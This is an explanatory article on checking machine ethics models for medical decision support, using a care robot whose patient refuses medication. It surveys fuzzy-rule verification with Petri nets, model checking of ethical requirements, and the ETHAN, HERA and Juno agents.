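# Verifying and validating machine ethics models in medical decision support

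## What an ethical decision model is and what checking it means

An ethical decision model is a computer program that takes the morally relevant facts of a case and recommends an action. Researchers who build such programs for medicine have worked on the same small case since at least 2006. In this case, a care robot brings a competent adult patient her medicine on time, and she refuses to take it. The robot can accept her refusal as final, try again later, or try now to change her mind. A program that only advises a nurse would have the same three options.

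In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described a human professional whose patient refuses medicine. The professional could either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, replaced the professional with a robot and split the second option into trying again later and trying again now. Neither version allows anyone to force the medicine on the patient, because medical ethics rules that out. According to a commentary in I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, a competent patient may refuse any treatment, even one that would save her life.

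Both versions describe the conflict with the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal. Beneficence favours another attempt because the medicine would do her good, and non-maleficence does too if going without it would harm her. Justice is not at issue here, since nobody else's care depends on her answer. *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) similarly links accepting the refusal to autonomy, trying again now to beneficence and non-maleficence, and trying later to both beneficence and autonomy.

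Anderson and her co-authors treat the four principles as prima facie duties, so each one binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Beauchamp and Childress give no procedure for working out which duty is stronger in a given case, and an ethical decision model is an attempt to supply one.

Autonomy doesn't always count against a second attempt, though. Anderson and colleagues call a refusal fully autonomous only if the patient understands her condition and the likely consequences of going untreated, if outside pressure (such as from relatives or lack of money) isn't forcing her decision, and if pain, drugs or a passing irrational fear aren't driving it. A patient who refuses because she has mixed up two tablets has not exercised much autonomy yet, and asking again may help her do so. In their contrasting example, a man refuses, because of long-held religious beliefs, an antibiotic that would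 almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection. They consider his refusal fully autonomous and conclude that the professional must accept it, even though he will probably die.

### Three kinds of model

Some models run on hand-written rules. For Dyoub and Lisi's model, experts wrote *fuzzy rules*, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and the program applies them to the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition. Developers of other models supply cases that ethicists have already decided, and a learning algorithm derives general weights or rules from them. MedEthEx, by Anderson and her co-authors, and the later METHAD both work this way. The third kind is the general language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions on almost anything. A clinician can describe the refusal to one in ordinary words and ask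 what to do, although nobody wrote rules or picked training cases for that purpose.

Writers in machine ethics, the study of ethical reasoning by computers, call writing rules the "top-down" approach and learning from data the "bottom-up" approach. Hybrids combine the two. How a model gets its answers largely determines how it can be checked. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), Dennis and Fisher point out that long-established methods for proving programs correct also apply to explicit rules, including rules that a program has learned and then stored in symbolic form. They think formal proof may be beyond present methods for systems that learn purely from data, which leaves informal approaches such as testing. The same presumably applies to general language models.

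Ethical decision models are easy to confuse with two other kinds of medical software. A diagnostic tool estimates a fact about the patient's body, such as the likelihood of infection. A preference predictor estimates what a patient would choose, typically when she can no longer say. An ethical decision model may use either estimate as an input, but it outputs a recommendation about what someone ought to do. In the refusal case, a diagnostic tool could estimate the severity of the illness. A preference predictor would add little, because the patient has just stated the preference that gives rise to the dilemma.

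### Verification, validation, credibility and clinical acceptability

A program of this sort cannot choose its own standards of right and wrong, so, according to Dennis and Fisher, its developer or deployer is responsible for ensuring that its reasoning is ethical. Checking a model involves several tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*Verification* is checking that a model is built correctly, that is, that it meets its written specification. Suppose a hospital's specification requires the robot to give exactly one of the three answers for every patient, and never to answer "try again now" when the risk of harm is low. A verifier tries to establish that the program does this for all inputs. Whether the hospital asked for the right thing is no part of the job. A robot with the specification "keep pressing the patient until she takes the tablet" could pass verification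 without a blemish. (Dyoub and Lisi use the word more narrowly, for finding structural faults in a set of rules, such as a missing rule or two rules that contradict each other.)

*Validation* means checking that the right model was built, one whose advice fits what the model is meant to represent. This requires a *referent*, a standard to compare the model with, such as a set of rules or judgments from clinicians, patients or ethicists. Dyoub and Lisi distinguish two ways a model can fail this comparison. It may lack a rule or fact that its users think relevant, or it may give a different answer from the referent on the same input.

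The refusal case offers a plausible example of each. A clinician worksheet in the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools* includes, under respect for autonomy, the question of whether the patient has been told of the benefits and risks and has understood them. Dyoub and Lisi's model takes only severity and mental condition as inputs, so a clinician using the worksheet would find that information missing. If the man refusing the antibiotic is entered as severely ill and in good mental condition, their rules give a medium risk and the answer "try again later", whereas Anderson and her co-authors would have the professional accept his refusal. The mismatch doesn't prove the rules wrong, since "good mental condition" is a cruder notion than a fully autonomous refusal, but no inspection of the rules' form would have revealed it.

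*Credibility* is justified trust, based on evidence, in a model's output for one stated use. That use, called the *context of use*, specifies who uses the model, for which decision, and with what other information. The same model can therefore be credible for one use and not for another. Suppose a model agreed with a panel of ethicists on most of a few dozen refusals. A hospital might reasonably find this enough evidence if a nurse reads the model's suggestion before making her own decision, but far too little if a robot relies on the model while alone at night with a patient who is skipping her heart medicine. A result from competent adults also would not carry over to patients with dementia.

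*Clinical acceptability* is whether clinicians, patients and institutions have good reason to use the model's advice in care, and do so. Both conditions are needed, because a busy ward may follow a poor model to save time, and patients may reject a well-supported one because they don't want a machine arguing with them about their medication. The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew a related distinction at a 2019 seminar (proceedings published by Fisher, List and colleagues as *Ethics and Trust*, 2019). He argued that people can trust a process, and that certifying a robot can earn this kind of trust. They can also trust that the robot's values match their own, but this depends on a match between the robot and the individual user, which certification can't provide. If he is right, a patient may accept that the robot went through every required test and still have no reason to let it persuade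 her.

### Why ethics is harder to check than diagnosis

Testers can often compare a diagnostic tool's answer with a biopsy, a culture or the later course of the disease. These standards are imperfect, but doctors broadly agree on what they measure. Ethical advice often has no agreed right answer to compare with. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a comparison of existing systems, reports no consensus on which ethics to implement in machines, how to implement them, or how to validate the result, and it gives the lack of generally accepted test cases as one reason. Dennis and Fisher ask how anyone can state general requirements for such a system without being able to define the correct output for a given input.

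Human judgments are also an unstable referent. Dennis and Fisher cite the trolley problems, thought experiments in which someone must choose, for instance, whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Small differences in how the problem is presented lead to large differences in what people think is right. A validator who collects verdicts on the refusal case faces the same problem, since "she rejects her treatment" and "she won't take her pill" may get different answers.

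Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. If the man who refused the antibiotic dies, his death confirms the medical forecast but doesn't show that the professional should have kept pressing him. Anderson and her co-authors expected him to die and still judged that the professional should accept his refusal. Follow-up can't reveal how much weight autonomy deserved, though it can reveal that a model had a fact wrong, such as whether the patient understood her diagnosis.

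There are partial ways round this problem. Medicine may be a better place to start than most fields because, according to Anderson and her co-authors, biomedical ethicists agree on the preferable action more often than other applied ethicists do. They therefore train their program only on cases where ethicists have reached a consensus. In a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), Tatjana Kochetkova goes further and suggests limiting medical machines to "consensus cases", those that professional codes of conduct already cover. A validator would then have a firm standard to check the machine against, but the machine would give no advice in disputed cases, where a clinician is most likely to want it.

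Another response is to drop the search for a right answer and ask the people affected to approve the model's values. Drawing on a mistake of their own, Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that a model is correct by construction, and needs no further verification, if patients, clinicians and managers can read its rules and sign them off.

Dennis and Fisher had worked on a smart-home controller that followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, it forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In their scenario, a fire breaks out at night and people can leave the house only if the lights are on. The developers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The total of +9 favours evacuation, but the lights had a negative value and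 were the means of getting people out. The controller therefore ruled the plan impermissible and did not evacuate the house. Each line of the model looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have missed the problem, particularly those without training in how such systems reason. The developers at first disagreed about how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights, so that the lights themselves no longer count as a bad means.

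This example shows that approving every rule is different from approving what the rules jointly imply, though it can't show how often sign-off fails. A set of rules for medication refusals could also have implications that the people who approved it didn't expect.

### Two classes of property

Dennis and Fisher concede that "always choose the most ethical action" may be impossible to state formally, and they propose two classes of property that developers can state and check.

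One class concerns whether the program carries out its ethical reasoning correctly. Often this means showing that it always picks the least unethical option according to the theory it is supposed to follow. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a robot controller that ranked tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they used as a test code despite its well-known shortcomings. They gave the controller every possible combination of rankings for two or three tasks. It chose a task that broke the third law (protect yourself) only when every alternative broke the first (do not harm humans) or the second (obey orders). This showed that the controller followed Asimov's order of priorities but, as they acknowledge, not that anyone affected by the robot shares those priorities.

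The other class of properties concerns whether the developers chose the right ethical rules. They decide which action is correct in a specific scenario, then check that the system selects it. One such property is "Whenever there is a fire, evacuate, by day or by night." The smart home failed it even though its reasoning followed the theory.

Dennis and Fisher say that the two classes correspond in many ways to verification and validation. For the refusal dilemma, a property of the reasoning might be that a model which ranks autonomy above beneficence never recommends trying again when accepting the refusal would respect autonomy better. A property of the rules might be that the model accepts the refusal of any patient who is competent, informed and free from pressure. Both can be checked with the same rigour, but the second requires someone to have settled the right answer beforehand. Nearly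 everyone agrees that people should leave a burning house, but there is no such agreement about whether to accept a frightened patient's refusal of a useful drug when she only half understands her illness. In her case, a scenario check only tests the model against the opinion of whoever wrote the scenario.

Formal evaluation of either sort was rare when researchers last counted. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, December 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, in medicine and elsewhere. More than half gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest split about evenly between tests and some form of formal proof, so fewer than a quarter offered a proof. The survey predates clinicians' ability to put ethical questions to today's general language models. Dyoub and Lisi also described formal evaluation as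 rare in July 2025, but they relied on an earlier source and did not count again.

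## Writing ethical rules and checking them for structural faults

Dyoub and Lisi's fuzzy model of the refusal dilemma is small enough to check by hand. In July 2025 they wrote it as a formal specification, translated that into a diagram, and searched the diagram for structural faults. They found none, but the fuzzy part of the model violates an assumption their result depends on.

The specification lists the model's name, the morally relevant facts, the levels of risk, the possible actions and the rules. Risk here means the risk of physical harm to the patient.

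### From two scores to a recommendation

The robot starts from two scores between 0 and 10, one for the severity of the patient's illness and one for her mental condition. On both scales 10 is the worst, so a mental score of 10 describes a severely depressed patient. According to *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the risk calculation, a doctor sets the severity score at periodic check-ups and stores it in the patient's record. The robot works out the mental score from a conversation with the patient and from signs such as her movements and facial expression.

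The model then turns each score into words. Severity can be low, medium or high, and mental condition can be good, average or bad. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, which a score can belong to partly. A *membership function* gives the degree of belonging, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Dyoub and Lisi use trapezoidal functions with corners at *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. For a score *x*, the degree rises from 0 to 1 between *a* and *b* as (*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), stays at 1 until *c*, and falls to 0 at *d* as (*d* − *x*)/(*d* − *c*).

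Suppose "low severity" is fully true up to a score of 2 and falls to 0 at 4, while "medium severity" rises from 0 at 2 and is fully true from 4. A patient with a score of 3.6 then has low severity to degree (4 − 3.6)/2 = 0.2 and medium severity to degree (3.6 − 2)/2 = 0.8.

Three risk rules turn the two conditions into a level of risk, and three action rules turn the risk into one of the robot's answers. Together they give one outcome for each pair of levels:

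| | Good mental condition | Average mental condition | Bad mental condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low severity** | low risk: accept | low risk: accept | low risk: accept |
| **Medium severity** | low risk: accept | medium risk: try again later | high risk: try again now |
| **High severity** | medium risk: try again later | high risk: try again now | high risk: try again now |

Each rule also has a *certainty factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly its conclusion follows from its conditions. The factor is 0.8 for the low-risk rule, 0.7 for the medium-risk rule and 0.9 for the high-risk rule. Each action rule has the same factor as the risk rule whose conclusion it uses. Dyoub and Lisi do not derive the factors from data.

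To apply a rule whose conditions must all hold, the model takes the smallest truth degree among the conditions and multiplies it by the certainty factor. If several sets of conditions lead to the same conclusion, the model uses the highest result.

Suppose the mental condition of the patient with a severity of 3.6 is good to degree 1. Low severity with a good mental condition gives low risk to degree min(0.2, 1) × 0.8 = 0.16. Medium severity with a good mental condition also gives low risk, to degree min(0.8, 1) × 0.8 = 0.64. The higher degree is used, so low risk is true to degree 0.64. The action rule multiplies this by 0.8 again, which gives "accept her refusal" a degree of 0.512. No other action gets any support, since every rule that leads to medium or high risk has a condition with degree 0. Her severity belongs to two sets, but this causes no conflict here because both lead to low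 risk.

### Translating the rules into a Petri net

Verification begins by putting the rules into a standard form, which Dyoub and Lisi take from work by Yang, Tsai and Chen (2003) on checking fuzzy rule sets. Each rule in this form has one conclusion and one list of conditions, all of which must hold. The original rule for medium risk applies to either high severity with a good mental condition or medium severity with an average one, so normalisation splits it into two rules. The three risk rules become four, two and three rules, and the action rules, which are already in the right form, bring the total to twelve. The split leaves the truth degrees unchanged, because multiplying the larger of two numbers by 0.7 gives the same result as multiplying both by 0.7 and then taking the larger.

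The twelve rules then become a *Petri net*, a diagram of places and transitions that shows which rules can fire, and in what order. Each statement, such as "severity is low", becomes a place, drawn as a circle. There are six input levels, three risk levels and three actions, so the net has twelve places. Each rule becomes a transition, drawn as a bar, with arrows from its conditions and an arrow to its conclusion. A token in a place means that the statement holds. In a fuzzy Petri net, each token also has a truth degree, and each transition has its rule's certainty factor.

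The last step before the search for faults is to build the *reachability graph*, which shows every state the net can reach from a given starting state. Dyoub and Lisi write a state, or marking, as a list of twelve entries, with 1 for a place that holds a token and 0 for an empty one. In the run they described in July 2025, which starts from low severity and a good mental condition, the first transition fires and fills "low risk", then the tenth fires and fills "accept".

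fEDM+, the follow-up that Dyoub and Lisi published in February 2026, has a fuller graph with fifteen markings. Nine are starting states, one for each cell of the table above, and the other six are the three risk levels and the three actions. Every path goes from the inputs to a risk level and then to an action. The markings record only whether a token is present, so the graph doesn't include the truth degrees.

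### The four structural faults

Dyoub and Lisi look for incompleteness, inconsistency, circularity and redundancy, and illustrate each with a few abstract rules. The examples below apply the same patterns to the refusal dilemma.

*Incompleteness* means that the rule set lacks a rule. Consider these two rules:

- If severity is high and the patient is confused, then risk is high.
- If severity is high, then the case is urgent.

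Suppose that no input or other rule establishes whether the patient is confused, and that no rule uses the fact that a case is urgent. The first rule can then never fire, because one of its conditions can never be met. The second rule fires, but its conclusion has no effect.

*Inconsistency* means that the rules yield contradictory conclusions from the same facts:

- If severity is high and the mental condition is bad, then risk is high.
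- If risk is high and a nurse is present, then try again now.
- If severity is high, the mental condition is bad and a nurse is present, then do not try again now.

A reader might miss the clash between the last two rules because their conditions look different. It arises only when the first rule establishes that the risk is high, which is a condition of the second rule.

*Circularity* means that the rules lead back to where they started:

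- If risk is high, then the case is urgent.
- If the case is urgent, then severity is high.
- If severity is high, then risk is high.

A program that applies these rules may never stop, and "risk is high" becomes evidence for itself.

*Redundancy* means that a rule does no work:

- If severity is low, then risk is low.
- If severity is low and the mental condition is good, then risk is low.

In ordinary logic, the second rule is redundant because it adds nothing to the first. An exact duplicate is also redundant, as is a rule whose conclusion is among several that another rule draws from the same conditions. With certainty factors, however, a logically redundant rule can still affect the output. If the first rule had a factor of 0.8 and the second 0.95, the second would raise the degree of low risk for patients in good mental condition.

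Dyoub and Lisi report that the refusal model has none of these faults. They find that all the places and transitions exist, the graph has no loops, and no transition is redundant. They check for inconsistency by considering whether two levels of one property, such as low and high risk, can be true together, and in the published graph this never happens. Within its limited scope, the table supports these findings. Each of its nine cells has exactly one outcome, and a loop is impossible because every arrow runs from inputs to risk or from risk to actions.

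Their argument that the rules are complete is weaker than it looks. Suppose the experts had forgotten the rule for high severity with a bad mental condition. Other rules would still use "high severity" and "bad mental condition", and others would still lead to high risk, so there would be no dangling conditions or dead-end conclusions. Yet the robot would have no answer for the sickest patients in the worst mental state. A verifier would find the gap only by starting the net from that combination and seeing that nothing fires. The February graph, with its nine starting states, would reveal such a gap, but the single run described in July would not.

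### Three checks on the principles

In fEDM+, Dyoub and Lisi tag every rule, including the action rules, with one or more ethical principles. The low-risk rule is tagged with autonomy, the medium-risk rule with beneficence, and the high-risk rule with both non-maleficence and beneficence. The program can use these tags to explain a recommendation by the principles behind it, and they make three further checks possible.

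The *coverage* check tests whether each principle on a list appears on at least one rule. Dyoub and Lisi list autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence, and all three appear. They leave out justice, and the model would have failed the check if they had included it. Leaving it out is defensible for this dilemma, but the result depends partly on which principles the developers chose to list.

A tag can also pass the coverage check without being appropriate. If a patient's illness is mild and her mental condition is bad, the model rates the risk as low and accepts her refusal, and both rules are tagged "autonomy". Such a refusal may not be fully autonomous by the standard of Anderson and her co-authors, but the check still counts the tag.

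For the *conflict* check, the developers first declare certain pairs of principles incompatible. Two rules conflict if their tags form such a pair and both rules are enabled in the same marking. Dyoub and Lisi define a rule as enabled when all its conditions have a truth degree above zero. For the refusal case, they declare one pair incompatible, autonomy and non-maleficence, and report that no marking enables rules for both principles with incompatible conclusions. They do not declare autonomy and beneficence incompatible, although these principles also conflict when a patient refuses a useful drug. The rule for "try again later" is tagged with both autonomy and beneficence, so declaring that pair would have put the conflict inside a single rule.

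The *redundancy* check looks for rules with the same conditions, conclusion and tags. The refusal model has none. Duplicates would matter more here than in the July version because fEDM+ calculates its explanations by adding up the contributions of rules to each principle. Each rule that fired and has the principle's tag contributes its degree of activation multiplied by its certainty factor.

For the patient with a severity of 3.6 and a good mental condition, autonomy scores 0.64 from the risk rule and 0.512 from the action rule, a total of 1.152. Duplicating the risk rule would raise the total to 1.792 without changing the patient or the recommendation. Normalisation can similarly raise the score, to 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.312, if the program counts the two normalised risk rules separately. An auditor comparing such scores would need to know which version of the rules produced them.

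### When two levels are true at once

The model therefore passed all the checks that Dyoub and Lisi applied. But each of the nine starting states has exactly one true level of severity and one true level of mental condition, and real scores often don't fit this pattern. For example, a severity of 3.6 was partly low and partly medium.

A designer can't move the corners of the trapezoids to remove the overlap between neighbouring sets without leaving a gap. In the 2024 paper, Dyoub and Lisi require each trapezoid to have sloping sides. If "low severity" faded to 0 before "medium severity" began to rise, or exactly where it began, both would have degree 0 for at least one score. No risk rule could fire at that score, so the robot would have no answer.

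Dyoub and Lisi's results also show overlap. In a 2024 example with five levels per input, a severity of 3.5 and a mental score of 2 gave a risk of 35%, which they describe as between low and medium. In February 2026, they reported a run in which "try again now" had a degree of 0.81 and "try again later" a degree of 0.49. They present these figures as scores for how closely the model matches different stakeholders' rules, but when a stakeholder expects a single action, their formula reduces to the degree the model gives that action, so both actions were active in the same run.

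To see what this does to the conflict check, take a patient with a severity of 3.2 on the illustrative scale. Her severity is low to degree 0.4 and medium to degree 0.6. Let her mental condition be fully bad. Two risk rules now have all their conditions at least partly true:

- Low severity and a bad mental condition give low risk, to degree min(0.4, 1) × 0.8 = 0.32. The tag is autonomy.
- Medium severity and a bad mental condition give high risk, to degree min(0.6, 1) × 0.9 = 0.54. The tags are non-maleficence and beneficence.

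The disagreement carries over to the action rules, where "accept" gets 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256 and "try again now" gets 0.54 × 0.9 = 0.486. Both risk rules are enabled by the February definition, and their tags include the incompatible pair, since the robot cannot both accept the refusal as final and immediately try to change the patient's mind. The check is meant to find this kind of conflict. The reported pass is correct for a simpler model in which every score fits exactly one word, but not for the fuzzy one.

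The case isn't rare either. If only neighbouring levels overlap, each input can be fully in one of three levels or between two neighbouring ones, which makes five conditions. Two inputs then give 25 combinations, of which the published graph covers nine. Of the other sixteen, seven contain a conflict between a rule tagged autonomy and one tagged non-maleficence. In most of the seven, the conflict is between "try again later", which is tagged autonomy, and "try again now", which is tagged non-maleficence. The reported run with degrees of 0.81 and 0.49 is one of these.

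Dyoub and Lisi later revised the rules so that low severity with a bad mental condition counts as medium risk. The patient described above would then no longer jump from low to high risk, but she would still fall between trying later and trying now, so the conflict would remain.

Fuzzy systems are meant to let several rules fire together, so one could argue that the two active rules represent the dilemma faithfully and that their truth degrees settle it. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it implies that the definition of a conflict is too strict. The developers could instead flag a conflict only when both rules reach a minimum truth degree. The case above would still count as a conflict at a minimum of 0.3, but not at 0.5. Someone would have to justify the chosen minimum, because it would determine which conflicts are reported to the hospital.

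If the robot picks the action with the highest degree, the certainty factors also affect its ethical choices. For a patient with fully medium severity whose mental condition is average to degree 0.6 and bad to degree 0.4, "try again later" gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294 and "try again now" gets 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The robot will therefore press her now, even though "average" describes her better than "bad". The factors are meant to express confidence in the rules, but here they lead the robot to intervene at once. The structural checks don't test whether 0.7 and 0.9 are the right numbers.

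Adding the missing starting states to the graph would not fully repair the check, because in the published markings a rule's input places are empty after it fires. For the patient with a severity of 3.2, whichever risk rule fired first would use up the token for "bad mental condition" and block the other. The answer would then depend on the firing order, which has no moral significance. A sound check would keep the input tokens in place so that both rules could fire.

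The program that actually runs also has an averaging step that the net lacks. Before applying the action rules, it merges the partly true risk levels into one percentage, the *centroid*, which is the balance point of the area under the combined risk curve. For this patient the centroid falls between low and high risk, and it could land in the medium range. The robot would then try again later, although neither of the rules that fired leads to medium risk. This may be a sensible compromise, but Dyoub and Lisi's sketch of a proof that the net and the rules are equivalent covers only the firing of rules. Verifying the net therefore leaves part of the program unchecked.

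### What a clean result proves

For patients whose scores fit one level of each input, the checks establish that the robot always reaches exactly one answer, and does so in two steps. A hospital would want at least this much before looking at the content of the rules, since a model with a missing or contradictory rule may fail even if its ethics are good.

A rule set can pass every structural check and still contain an obvious mistake. Dyoub and Lisi's 2024 table has five levels for each input and gives one outcome for each of the 25 combinations. At high severity, the estimated risk is very high when the patient's mental condition is average, falls to high when it is bad, and returns to very high when it is very bad. Dyoub and Lisi give no reason for the drop, which is probably a slip. A search for structural faults would not find it because it creates no gap, loop, contradiction or duplicate.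 A verifier would have to state separately that risk must never fall as the mental condition worsens, and then test the table against that requirement, which the three-level table of July 2025 would meet.

Structural checks also can't test what the inputs mean. The 2024 paper uses a single mental score for whether the patient is "lucid or depressed", but a patient can be depressed and lucid, or cheerful and confused about what the medicine is for. Mood and lucidity both bear on how autonomous a refusal is, and the model can't distinguish them. The checks can't detect this fault because "bad mental condition" is only the label of a place in the net, and changing the label wouldn't change the net's structure.

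Model size limits verification in practice. In February 2026 Dyoub and Lisi had implemented the full model in Python but still listed automated verification as future work. Twelve rules are manageable by hand, but a model with *n* inputs and *k* levels for each has *kⁿ* combinations to cover, and describing a realistic patient takes more than two inputs. Dyoub and Lisi ask what should happen if the patient has other health problems, or if her blood pressure or temperature is out of range. Adding blood pressure and temperature at three levels each would raise the number of combinations from 9 to 81, and ten inputs would give 59,049. If the verifier also included scores that fall between neighbouring levels, each input would have five cases, and ten inputs would give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

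Experts can shorten the list by writing rules that ignore some of the inputs. The 2024 table covers its 25 combinations in 17 lines because it leaves out the mental condition when severity is very high or very low. Each omission is also an ethical judgement. Under that table, a patient with a very severe illness gets the same risk rating whether she is lucid or deeply depressed, and the robot uses that rating to decide whether to accept her refusal.

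## Testing an ethical requirement in every modelled situation

*Model checking* automatically searches every situation in a formal model for one that breaks a stated requirement. It tests how a rule set behaves, while structural checks, such as those that Dyoub and Lisi ran on their Petri net, test its form. Researchers have applied model checking and closely related methods to ethical rules for aircraft, smart homes and care robots.

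### How the search works

The developer first builds a formal model of the decision-maker, listing the facts that can vary, the available actions and how each event changes the situation. For the robot whose patient refuses medicine, the facts could be the three levels of severity and three of mental condition in Dyoub and Lisi's table. If the robot tries again later and the patient refuses again, the model moves to a new situation, so the search covers sequences of visits as well as single visits.

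The developer then writes the requirement in logic. Linear temporal logic, a common choice, has symbols for time: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A hospital that wants the robot to stop asking at some point could require:

□(refuses ∧ good mental condition → ◇ accept)

In words, whenever a patient in good mental condition refuses, the robot must accept the refusal then or later.

The model checker is a program that follows every possible sequence in the model. If a sequence breaks the requirement, the program returns it as a *counterexample*, which gives the developer the exact steps that lead to the fault. The refusal model has a counterexample if the robot applies the same table at every visit. For a severely ill patient in good mental condition, the table's answer is "try again later". If his condition stays the same and he refuses each time, the robot keeps coming back for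 ever. The structural checks can't find this fault because every cell of the table has exactly one answer. If the search ends without a counterexample, the requirement holds in every situation in the model.

Testing on sample cases gives a weaker guarantee. If a fault affects one situation in a thousand, 750 random tests have about a 47% chance (0.999⁷⁵⁰) of missing it. But a tester can test the finished robot with its real sensors, while a model leaves out most of the world. Searching every case also runs into the same rapid growth in combinations as the structural checks. Dennis and Fisher reduce the gap between model and program by using a tool that runs the agent's own code through every case, although the surroundings are still simulated.

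### Breaking a principle only as a last resort

One requirement suits almost any program that ranks its options. The program should break an ethical principle only when every alternative is at least as bad. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) describe how they and their colleagues checked this requirement for ETHAN, an agent for exceptional circumstances. A separate planner gives ETHAN several plans and labels each with the principles it would break. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an ethical policy, which orders the principles by how serious it is to break them.

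The test case was an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. The policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. There were four possible landing sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker tried every combination of available sites, of which there are 15 if at least one site is available. It confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

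The road and the field with power lines are both labelled "damage to property", so the policy can't distinguish them, though a pilot might well prefer one to the other. The search can't reveal this omission because the agent follows its policy perfectly.

The robot controller that ranked tasks by Asimov's laws had a similar check of its ranking, which was thorough for a program this small. For each law and each pair of tasks, the developers had the model checker try three possibilities: one task is better, the other is better, or they are equal. If these choices are independent, two tasks give 3³ = 27 combinations and three tasks give 3⁹ = 19,683. The larger figure includes circular rankings, which consistent scores could not produce.

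The proof takes both the order of the principles and the labels on the actions as given. The labels come from outside the ranking program. In the robot's case, a simulator predicted whether a person would walk into danger. Suppose a care robot used the same method to choose between pressing a patient to take a drug and waiting. If its planner wrongly labelled waiting as harmless, the proof would still hold, but the robot could leave the patient without a drug she needed.

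### HERA and Juno

The labels in ETHAN show only which principles a plan breaks. HERA (*hybrid ethical reasoning agents*) also represents how an action leads to its consequences. A HERA model contains actions, background facts, consequences and *mechanisms*, which are causal rules such as "people can see if it is day or the lights are on". Each ethical principle is a logical formula. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), the core of HERA is a model checker. It does a narrower check than the search described above, deciding whether a principle permits an action in the situation at hand. A person has to write the causal model beforehand, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* raises the concern that the agent can't revise it when circumstances change.

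Juno is a partial answer to this concern. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), placed HERA inside an agent that updates its values and background facts when the context changes. People still write the updates in advance. Their test case was a smart home with three actions: turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate. The contexts were day, night with people awake, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap presents. The developers checked one requirement:

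□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here B means the agent has recorded a fact, and D means it has attempted an action. The model checker covered every sequence of changing contexts, and the requirement held for two versions of the agent. The utilitarian version chooses the action with the highest total utility. The Kantian version first rejects any action that uses a person merely as a means, then uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose from the rest.

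The utilitarian and Kantian agents both passed the fire check, but they act differently when the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television. The utilitarian agent turns on the games console to keep the children quiet. The Kantian agent doesn't, because this plan uses the children for a goal that does not benefit them. Passing the fire check is therefore not evidence for either view of how the children should be treated.

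The wording of the requirement also limits what the proof guarantees. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and D records an attempt, whether or not anyone gets out. If the smoke detector fails, the agent never records a fire, so it meets the requirement whatever it does. A medical requirement such as "whenever the robot records a refusal as competent, it eventually accepts the refusal" could have the same weakness, because a robot that never records any refusal as competent would meet it.

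### The smart home that would not evacuate

The smart home that refused to evacuate at night was a version of Juno based on the doctrine of double effect. As Dennis and Fisher coded the doctrine, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
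4. No consequence with a negative utility is a causal means to one with a positive utility.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The program identifies causes by a "but for" test. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened if the program had switched off the first and left everything else alone.

With the lights valued at −1 and people's safety at +10, the agent has four options at night:

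| Option | What happens | Total utility | Why it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in the burning house | 0 | Total is not positive |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay | −1 | Total is not positive |
| Attempt to evacuate | People can't see, so they stay | 0 | Total is not positive |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | +9 | A bad effect is the means to a good one |

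The last option has by far the best total, but it fails the "but for" test. Without the lights, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights are a cause of people's safety, and because the lights have a utility of −1, they are a forbidden means. The size of the benefit is irrelevant to this condition, so the agent would have refused even if safety had a utility of a million.

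All four options are therefore forbidden. In the design that Dennis and colleagues describe, an agent with no permissible action does nothing by default. So the house does nothing, even though the doctrine as coded also forbids leaving people in the fire.

Daytime tests would have missed the problem, because people can leave without the lights during the day. A requirement that covers both day and night reveals it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on stakeholders' sign-off. They expect some developers to respond by insisting on more careful interviews about values, but argue that this won't always be possible because some systems may learn their users' values after deployment. Such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever its rules change, and flag preferences that conflict with them.

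Their suggested repair moves the −1 from the lights to the electricity they use. If the program switches off only the electricity use, the lights stay on and people still escape, so the cost is no longer a means to their safety. The total is still +9. An example model in the 2021 Juno paper already attaches the cost to electricity.

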